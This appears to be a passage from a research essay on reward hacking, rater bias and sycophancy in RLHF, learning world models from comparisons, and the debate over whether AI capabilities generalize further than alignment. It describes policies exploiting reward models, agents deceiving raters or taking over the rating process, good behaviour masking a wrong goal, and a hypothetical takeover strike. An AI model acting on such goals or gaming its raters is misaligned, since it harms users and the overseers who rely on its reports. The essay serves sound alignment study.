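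Ackermann and colleagues reuse the old labels by reweighting each comparison. If the current policy is three times as likely as the original one to write the preferred response and twice as likely to write the other, that comparison counts six times. This improved results on summarization and chatbot tasks without any new labels. But the bound on the method's error grows with the largest weight. If the policy has changed a lot, a few old comparisons may account for most of the total weight, and they may not closely resemble the policy's present responses. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) instead keeps the reward model current by feeding it the policy's internal activity and updating a small component in every round of training.

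Developers can also search for the reward model's mistakes before the policy finds them. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a separate language model to write responses that one reward model rated highly and another rated poorly. Against three leading reward models, this attack succeeded more than 80% of the time. It found high-scoring responses with no punctuation or with random text in the middle. The researchers then added about 1,000 of the bad responses to the training data, each marked as worse than an ordinary response, and repeated the process. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked, and policies could train for three times as many steps before reward hacking appeared.

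The method needs no human labels because it treats strong disagreement between two reward models as a sign of a bad response. This holds only for extreme cases, since the correlation between disagreement and gold score was −0.70 for responses written by the attacking model and −0.05 for ordinary ones. A mistake that both reward models share produces no disagreement, so the reward model could still have had errors when the attack failed after two rounds.

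Removing one exploit can also lead the policy to another. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), policies were rewarded for each step of a written solution, and some learned to write empty or meaningless responses, or to stop after a single step. Modifying the reward model eliminated these exploits, but the policy then put its entire solution into one long step. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that penalizing length in preference training may similarly push the policy towards flattery or a confident tone.

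Repeated rounds are useful mainly because they bring in outside judgement. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) trained a small model on logic puzzles. Three rounds of preference training without access to the correct answers raised its accuracy from 31.0% to 44.1%, with smaller gains each time. A single round that used the correct answers reached 46.6%, and adding such a round after the other three raised accuracy to about 53%.

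All of these loops correct the reward model only after someone has judged a response or some other check has exposed a fault. For text, this is usually soon enough. But an agent that can devise a new plan might carry it out and do serious harm before anyone has labelled a similar plan.

### Errors that more labels do not remove

Wolf and colleagues treated the gold model's preferences as the truth in their experiments, so the labels could not be wrong. Human raters, however, make mistakes. Collecting more labels averages out random mistakes, but if raters tend to err in the same direction, it reinforces that error in the reward model.

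Suppose a user states a false belief in a prompt, and 60% of raters prefer an answer that agrees with it to one that corrects it. Increasing the number of labels from 100 to 10,000 reduces the standard error of the estimated share from 4.9 percentage points to 0.5, but the estimate still settles at 60%. The agreeing answer therefore ends up with a reward that is higher by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41.

Optimization then turns this small lead into a much larger change in behaviour. Shapira and colleagues analyse the usual form of RLHF, which maximizes reward with a penalty for KL divergence. In the ideal solution, the probability of each response is proportional to

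(original probability) × exp(β × reward)

where β here stands for the strength of the optimization. If the original policy agreed with the false belief 30% of the time and β is 5, the odds of agreeing rise by a factor of 1.5⁵, or 7.6, and the optimized policy agrees 76% of the time. A policy that hardly ever agreed with false beliefs to begin with would still hardly ever do so.

When there are many possible answers and the reward model can fit the raters' choices exactly, the learned reward favours agreeing answers only if the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, averaged over every pair of one agreeing and one correcting answer, is positive. Raters can therefore prefer agreement in most pairs while the learned reward favours correction. For example, if agreeing answers win 60% of the time against nine out of ten corrections, but only 1% of the time against the tenth, the average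 is slightly negative.

To see how often real reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues collected 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers for each of many prompts containing a user's mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring response from larger samples made the policy agree with the mistake more often on those prompts and correct it more often on the others. These results confirm that whether a reward model favours agreement or correction predicts which of the two optimization will increase, but they do not establish how much of the bias came from raters rather than from the training of the reward models.

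As a remedy, Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty on agreement with false beliefs that is just large enough to keep the policy from agreeing more than it originally did. In the example above, a penalty of 0.41 returns the rate of agreement to 30%. To use the penalty, designers must already have decided that such agreement is a fault, and they need a detector that still recognises it as the policy learns to evade detection. Shapira and colleagues also suggest having someone other than a prompt's author judge the answers, since the author may share the prompt's mistake. They present this as an untested conjecture.

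Raters also tend to prefer longer answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an estimate that choosing the longer answer reproduces about 57% of human choices in two public datasets. Part of this preference is reasonable, because some questions need long answers. Methods that suppressed the effect of length lowered the reward model's overall accuracy and more than doubled its failures on prompts where people favoured the longer answer. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government site where people compare language models, lists confident wording, emojis and response speed as other likely influences.

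Agreement between raters does not reveal a bias that they share. If three raters all preferred the flattering answer every time, their agreement would be 100%. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports agreement among three raters of 71.9% on comparisons that test for length, 74.1% for sycophancy and 85.7% for vagueness. This measure counts a two-to-one vote as two thirds, so a score of 71.9% means the raters were unanimous only about one time in six. Such frequent disagreement is a sign of noise, which more votes would reduce.

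Extra pay does not necessarily reduce human raters' errors. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) studied people who checked labels suggested by an AI system, and found that bonuses for the best performers made no meaningful difference. Participants made fewer corrections and missed more errors when they had to supply a correction for every label they marked as wrong. People with a favourable view of AI also missed more errors, although over half of the participants did not answer the survey about their views. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes that one person's errors might also vary during a session if the conditions of the work change the rater's state.

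A policy can also learn to produce work that raters misjudge. Dragan describes a study in which RLHF raised human evaluators' ratings while actual performance fell, because the policy's outputs became harder to evaluate. In such a case, relabelling the latest outputs would collect labels where raters are least reliable.

### One comparison, two questions

People can also correct a world model by comparing clips. With RENEW, which Bhamidipaty and colleagues developed for this, raters pick the more realistic clip, because if they were asked which clip is better at the task, they might prefer one where the agent goes through a wall.

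In most of their experiments, each clip is a single transition. If A and B are two possible outcomes of the same action, the Bradley–Terry formula then becomes

P(A ≻ B) = T̂(A) / (T̂(A) + T̂(B))

where T̂(A) is the probability that the world model gives to outcome A. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.8 to passing through the wall and 0.2 to stopping. It then predicts a 20% chance that the rater will find stopping more realistic. When the rater does, training shifts probability towards stopping. If the designers used answers about the task by mistake, training could make the robot's belief in the route through the wall even stronger.

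Learning dynamics this way from scratch takes a great many labels. Bhamidipaty and colleagues report that about 1 million comparisons were needed to reach an error comparable to that from 1,000 observed transitions. The comparison varies considerably between their four puzzle environments, as these average prediction errors show:

| Environment | Error after 1,000 transitions | Error after 1 million comparisons |
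|---|---|---|
| Maze, 10×10 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 |
| Sliding tiles, 5×5 | 0.6622 | 0.0105 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 0.0198 | 0.0181 |
| 2048 (merging tiles) | 1.2063 | 1.2024 |

The million labels were a budget, and the table does not show how few would have matched the transitions. On the sliding tiles, the comparisons reduced the error to about a sixtieth, so a much smaller number would probably have been enough. On *Sokoban* and *2048*, the differences are within the margin of error. In *2048*, new tiles appear at random, so no model can predict every outcome.

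The labels were also unusually accurate because they came from a program that had access to the true next state and always chose the prediction closer to it. Real raters would make mistakes, and some differences would be too small for them to see.

An observed transition carries more information than a comparison because it reveals the actual outcome, while a comparison reveals only which of two guesses is better, and both may be wrong. If 100 outcomes are equally likely, observing one provides log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, while a comparison provides at most 1 bit. This explains a factor of about 7, far short of 1,000. Many of the comparisons must therefore have added little to what the model already predicted, or the comparison budget was much larger than necessary.

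#### Repairing an existing world model

RENEW becomes more practical when the world model is already mostly right. It trains an ensemble of three models, collects comparisons mainly from states where they disagree, and measures the disagreement again after each round of training. Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested this on mazes, starting with models each trained on 500 transitions and adding 1,600 labels. The table gives the share of transitions the models predicted correctly.

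| Maze size | Before repair | Labels from randomly chosen states | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5×5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| 10×10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 15×15 | 87.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| 20×20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

With the same budget, RENEW removed about 77% of the errors in the 10×10 maze and about 58% in the 20×20 maze. In a longer test on *Sokoban*, choosing states by disagreement reduced the original model's error, while random selection increased it. But on two simple control tasks with continuous states, random selection did better when each query compared only two candidates.

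These tests measured prediction errors and uncertainty, but did not check whether a planner could still exploit the repaired models. A 10×10 maze has at most 400 combinations of square and move, so an accuracy of 97.2% could leave about 11 wrong predictions. A planner could exploit the model if just one of them was a shortcut through a wall. RENEW can also miss walls that all three models predict wrongly with high confidence.

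The results do not show how many observations it would take to match one label about values. The experiments did not involve training reward models, and no observation reveals the right reward the way a transition reveals the next state. A reward model also outputs a single number, while a world model predicts an entire state, so one comparison may constrain a reward model more tightly. Measuring this would require asking the same raters about both values and dynamics in the same clips, then training both models on their answers.

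Even then, raters' answers about realism could be checked independently, unlike their answers about success. If raters mistake a painted door for a real one, driving the robot up to it can reveal the mistake. But a clip that ends at the picture of the goal is as realistic as one that ends at the goal itself, and driving to both again would not show which one people want.

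## What this means for the claim that reality corrects beliefs but not values

The robot that hits the wall learns that the wall is solid, but the robot that reaches the picture learns nothing about which goal people want. Eliezer Yudkowsky based a much broader argument on this difference in *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay listing reasons to expect that AI systems far more capable than people would kill everyone. In items 21 and 22, he compares an agent's beliefs with its goals and writes that reality "hits back" at wrong predictions.

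### The argument

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the two items run roughly as follows:

1. Questions about what the world is like have something close to a single answer. A wrong belief leads to failed predictions, and these correct the belief.
2. A faulty way of forming beliefs also leads to failed predictions. Training then repairs it in a way that fits the rest of the agent's predictive machinery.
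3. Many different goals are coherent and remain stable when the agent reflects on them. If a goal fits the training cases but diverges from the designers' intentions elsewhere, it leads to no failed predictions.
4. A fairly simple core structure explains why complicated thinking machines work in so many settings. Alignment has no such core.
5. Therefore, once an agent's capabilities start to generalize far beyond its training, they generalize further than its alignment does.

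Yudkowsky's example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on more of their genes. It gave them a general ability to reason, which they eventually used to reach the Moon, although building rockets had never helped their ancestors reproduce. But it didn't make them want as many descendants as possible, and once they could make contraceptives, they used them. Nate Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), expects AI to follow the same pattern. In his account, the leap that gives a system mastery of physics and bioengineering also reveals that its alignment was shallow.

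In 2023, alignment researchers debated whether the complexity of human values still matters now that language models can describe those values well. One defender of Yudkowsky's position replied that complexity multiplies the difficulty when nothing corrects wrong preferences, though it isn't the problem by itself. A system that reasons well can find facts about the economy that its developers never taught it. But if they want it to value some complicated state of the economy, good reasoning will not fill in the details.

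An example with invented numbers shows how the multiplication works. Suppose an agent has to get 50 independent details right, and training leaves a 2% chance of error in each. The probability that all 50 are right is 36%. If later experience repairs 95% of the errors, the chance of error drops to 0.1% per detail and the probability rises to 95%. With 500 details, the probability is 0.004% without repair and 61% with it. Adding details lowers the probability in both cases, but by a much larger factor when nothing repairs the errors.

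The calculation counts even one wrong detail as a failure, which is a much stricter standard than Yudkowsky's. He writes that he would accept a powerful system with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. By that standard, a wrong detail matters only if it would lead to disaster through the agent's search.

### Whether training corrects values too

Another participant in the 2023 debate answered that the asymmetry depends on how people train the system. Training corrects whatever the loss function measures. If half of the training examples test a system's conduct and half test its knowledge, bad conduct raises the loss just as false statements do. The corrections also become finer as training goes on. For instance, a system that has learned never to lie will do badly on examples where lying to protect someone from a murderer is acceptable, and training on them will teach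 it the exception.

This reply is right about training. Gradient descent lowers an overrated reward in the same way that it lowers the probability of an impossible transition. But the labels come from different sources and at different rates. A robot that takes ten steps a second records 36,000 transitions an hour, each of which includes the correct answer. A person who compares two clips every 20 seconds supplies 180 judgements an hour. The robot still records transitions after the developers stop supervising it, but it receives no more judgements.

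Defenders of the argument add that good behaviour in training can come from the wrong goal. Suppose an agent wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible, but believes it can calculate more if it first produces the diamonds its trainers want. It produces them as diligently as an agent that values diamonds, so both agents have the same loss and training does not favour either.

A more recent defence of the argument compares two small flaws in a language model. One is a habit of expecting the answer to any problem with logarithms to start with the digit 2. If the model uses such an answer in a program that simulates a bridge in a storm, the simulation goes wrong, and the model can trace the fault to the habit and stop trusting it. The other flaw is a desire to make people dependent on the model, which it picked up while its developers were trying to teach it to be nice. If the model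 notices this desire, it can judge the desire only by its other desires, and it may decide to keep it.

Some participants in the debate replied that agents do face penalties for bad goals, because people may shut them down or modify them if they dislike those goals. But this gives an agent a reason to behave well only when people might find out, and the agent that wants digits of pi already has that reason.

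People also disagree about whether a training signal has to measure the right thing. Elsewhere on his list, Yudkowsky argues that human ratings don't reliably show whether an action was aligned. An agent can get high ratings by deceiving its raters or taking control of the rating process, and the best prediction of what raters will approve includes their systematic errors. Critics reply that a training signal doesn't have to be safe to maximize, because it is used to change the network, which may never come to pursue the signal itself. If developers penalize a model whenever they catch it lying, it may become honest, or it may learn to avoid only the lies they catch. To find out which has happened, the developers need another way to detect problems, which can also be wrong.

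### The case that alignment generalizes further

In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), Millidge reverses Yudkowsky's conclusion. By alignment he mainly means the ability to judge outcomes, which he thinks is easier to learn than the ability to bring them about. Reward models are often small, sometimes just a linear layer on top of a language model, yet they work. People also discuss their values constantly, so a language model learns about values along with everything else. In theory, checking a proof is easier than finding one. Young children know what they want long before they can get it, and adults, in his view, seldom fail by mistaking a bad situation for a good one. Finally, an agent that is unsure whether an outcome is good can assume it is bad and lose little, but one that is unsure how the world works has to explore, and with the right kind of caution.

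The success of small reward models is weaker evidence than it seems. The small layer relies on everything the language model underneath it has learned, so its size shows that knowledge of values is easy to extract from general knowledge. It doesn't show that the resulting score is hard to exploit. Assuming the worst about unfamiliar outcomes also works only if the agent can tell which outcomes are unfamiliar. Critics of Millidge's essay also question human judgement, pointing out that people disagree endlessly about questions such as whether a particular president was great, so many of them must be judging wrongly.

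The comparison with checking a proof needs more care because a planner must check a great many plans. Suppose that 1 in 100 candidate plans is good, and that a checker accepts every good plan and 1 in 1,000 of the bad ones. About 91% of the plans it accepts are then good. On a harder problem, where only one plan in a million is good, the same checker accepts about 1,000 bad plans for every good one, even though it is no worse at judging any single plan. The result is the same whether the checker is wrong about what a plan will lead to or about whether people would want that outcome.

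Millidge acknowledges that a reward model may have "adversarial modes", which a much more powerful policy could find if it optimized directly against the reward model without restraint. He adds that current systems typically have this gap in power. His case is therefore strong for judgements about ordinary outcomes but much weaker for outcomes found by a hard search.

According to a summary of his essay *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), Quintin Pope argues that evolution could shape human learning only indirectly, through the genome, whereas developers train the whole network directly. People's lack of interest in maximizing their descendants would then be weak evidence of what a directly trained network will value. Steven Byrnes reports in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), a review of the debate, that others dispute whether evolution failed at all.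 Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace point out that humanity has not died out and that most people still want children.

Byrnes also gives an example of the idea that Pope and Millidge share. He doesn't know how to make a super-plague, but he firmly opposes making one. People can have preferences about things nobody can do yet, so an agent that learns those preferences will have some guidance when those things become possible.

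Language models so far give this view some support, since they have gained many abilities without obviously losing what alignment training taught them. But *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* describes the models of its time as still simple enough for people to understand by reading what they did. The good results come from a period when people could label almost everything the models produced.

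### How much the agent learns on its own

Byrnes traces much of the disagreement to different assumptions about autonomy. He uses *autonomous learning* to mean a loop in which an agent generates ideas, keeps those that hold up, and builds on them. AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for board games, was able to learn this way by playing chess against itself because the rules determine who has won. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would also come out knowing more, even without new data or an automatic proof checker. They would select ideas by what Byrnes calls *discernment*, a sense of whether an idea is plausible and fits with what they already know.

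An agent that runs this loop keeps changing its own situation, because its discoveries give it options that did not exist during training. As Byrnes reads Yudkowsky and Soares, capabilities survive these changes because the loop works in any orderly universe, where experiments can show which ideas are true. Experiments can't show which of the new options are good, but if people take part in every turn of the loop, they can react to each option as it appears, and the optimists' argument works.

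The difference can be large even if the agent makes few mistakes about values. Suppose that in each round of learning, new options add 10 errors to the agent's beliefs and 2 to its objective. If acting then removes 80% of the belief errors each round, the number left at the end of a round settles at 2.5. Without human review, the errors in the objective reach 100 after 50 rounds. If people find and correct half of the objective's errors each round, the number left settles at 2. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how both camps could be right about the systems they have in mind.

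Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training. He instead imagines a designer, Ev, who built humans 100,000 years ago and wanted them to pass on their genes. Ev gave them sensible drives, such as a taste for sweet food, and tested them in the Africa of that time. If she returned today, she would find ice cream, video games and drugs that suppress the hunger she designed. Ev chose the reward function directly, as an AI developer does, so the story avoids Pope's objection. She would still be surprised, because she never supervised people while they transformed their surroundings.

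Developers can supervise more closely than Ev did, and Byrnes considers several reasons for hope. People might stay involved in the loop, as they do when they use language models as tools, but he doubts this will last because he expects developers to eventually build systems that run the whole loop themselves. A system's good motives might also persist while it learns, and he considers this neither assured nor hopeless. Or developers might build in an explicit goal, which Ev never managed to do, but the goal would have to survive repeated waves of new ideas without anyone correcting it. He leans towards pessimism overall. His judgement that no public model ran the loop to any significant degree applies to the models of early 2025.

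The loop also makes an agent's beliefs depend on its own judgement. Discernment is a learned evaluator of ideas, so an agent that generates ideas for a month and keeps the ones that seem best may collect many that only seem good. Byrnes imagines a critic who says that moral philosophy, economics and military strategy have few experiments to settle disputes and have made little progress. He thinks the critic exaggerates but has a point. The world corrects beliefs about chess and formal proofs much more reliably than beliefs about economies and wars, so Yudkowsky's first premise holds much better for some subjects than for others.

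### Untested beliefs and untested goals

Yudkowsky's contrast seems sharper than it is because it compares a belief the agent has tested with a goal it hasn't. Both a goal and a world model can fit all the training cases and go wrong elsewhere. The robot's model could have been right about every place in its data and still wrong about one wall. Until the robot drove to that wall, no prediction failed and no training step changed the model. Likewise, nothing exposed or corrected the mismatch between the goal and the picture until someone compared them.

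The agent's search also favours plans that depend on errors in its untested beliefs, like the movements that made fireballs vanish in the learned game, so the agent encounters these errors more often than it would by chance. Model exploitation therefore counts against the idea that beliefs are robust to the agent's own search. In the theoretical worst cases, small errors in beliefs can do more damage to long plans than equally small errors in rewards.

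A model that has learned the general rule that solid objects stop robots will make correct predictions about new walls, and a search will find fewer errors in it than in a list of memorized transitions. Yudkowsky's claim about a simple core, however, is about the machinery of thought, not particular beliefs such as this rule. Good machinery helps an agent correct a wrong belief after a failed prediction, or after noticing that the belief conflicts with others, but it doesn't guarantee that the belief was right when the agent made its plan.

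In a separate discussion, about testing AI agents in simulated worlds, one participant asked which approximation errors matter, using the example of an agent with a learned world model, a planner and a hand-written utility function. All three could be imperfect in the real world. The participant argued that errors in the world model, or in planning with limited computing power, don't necessarily push the agent to optimize strongly for the wrong utility function.

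The separation between beliefs and utility is correct about what the agent pursues, since the robot that believes in a route through the wall is still trying to reach the real goal. Until it learns about the wall, though, its plan will fail to reach that goal, just as the plan to visit the picture would. The separation also fails if the utility function depends on the learned model for the state of the world. If the model represents the real goal and a picture of it in the same way, even a perfectly written function of that representation will reward both.

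The evidence from agents that act supports Yudkowsky's first premise much more strongly. For example, retraining on a robot's own runs removed nearly all the optimistic errors that Guo and colleagues had found in their world model. Such corrections are possible only if the agent, or at least its developers, can try again. Yudkowsky stresses that people can't learn from an AI disaster that kills everyone, but the same limit applies to an agent's beliefs about a plan it can carry out only once.

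If the checker that accepts 1,000 bad plans for every good one makes its mistakes about physical consequences, an agent that tries the accepted plans in random order and crosses off the failures will go through about 500 of them, on average, before it finds the good plan. That may be acceptable for stacking blocks, but Yudkowsky himself points out that some tasks don't allow a thousand failed attempts. He uses this to argue that a system can do such tasks only if its abilities generalize far beyond its training. It is uncertain whether they would generalize that far when the agent's own search favours plans that depend on untested beliefs, and the fact that reality corrects beliefs afterwards doesn't settle this.

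### Withstanding optimization and recovering from it

Two claims about beliefs are easy to confuse. One is that beliefs *withstand* optimization, meaning that the agent can search harder without choosing increasingly overrated plans. The other is that they *recover* from optimization, meaning that after the agent carries out a plan that exploited an error, its observations reduce that error.

| | Withstands the agent's search? | Recovers after the agent acts? |
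|---|---|---|
| World model | Not in general, because search favours overrated plans | Often, if the agent can observe the result, represent the truth and try again |
| Reward model | Not in general, for the same reason | Only if people judge the result well and their judgement reaches the agent |

Yudkowsky's argument requires that an agent can correct errors in its beliefs, but not that those beliefs withstand optimization. An agent with many exploitable errors in its world model can still become steadily more capable, as long as it discovers those errors before they ruin it. If the errors in its objective remain, its capabilities will then generalize further than its alignment. Experiments in which planners exploit their world models therefore refute the stronger claim that beliefs are safe to optimize against, but not Yudkowsky's argument.

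The argument needs beliefs to recover, and objectives not to, under demanding conditions, including situations unlike those in training and the absence of human help. The reply about loss functions is right that this asymmetry is contingent. Byrnes argues that it depends mostly on how closely people supervise the agent and how well they judge what it does.

The argument from this asymmetry to a catastrophe requires the system to have more accurate beliefs. Yudkowsky describes a system that defeats humanity in a single strike. The system could not rehearse the whole strike, so the beliefs behind its plan would have to be accurate beforehand. Many earlier corrections on smaller problems could have made them accurate, much as engineers tested most of the steps of a Moon landing on earlier flights. Still, the system would be choosing among plans it had never tried, and its search would favour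 the ones it overrated, so its first attempt might well fail. A failed attempt could still do enormous harm. If both the system and its opponents survived, the failure would correct the system's beliefs about how to succeed without changing its objective.
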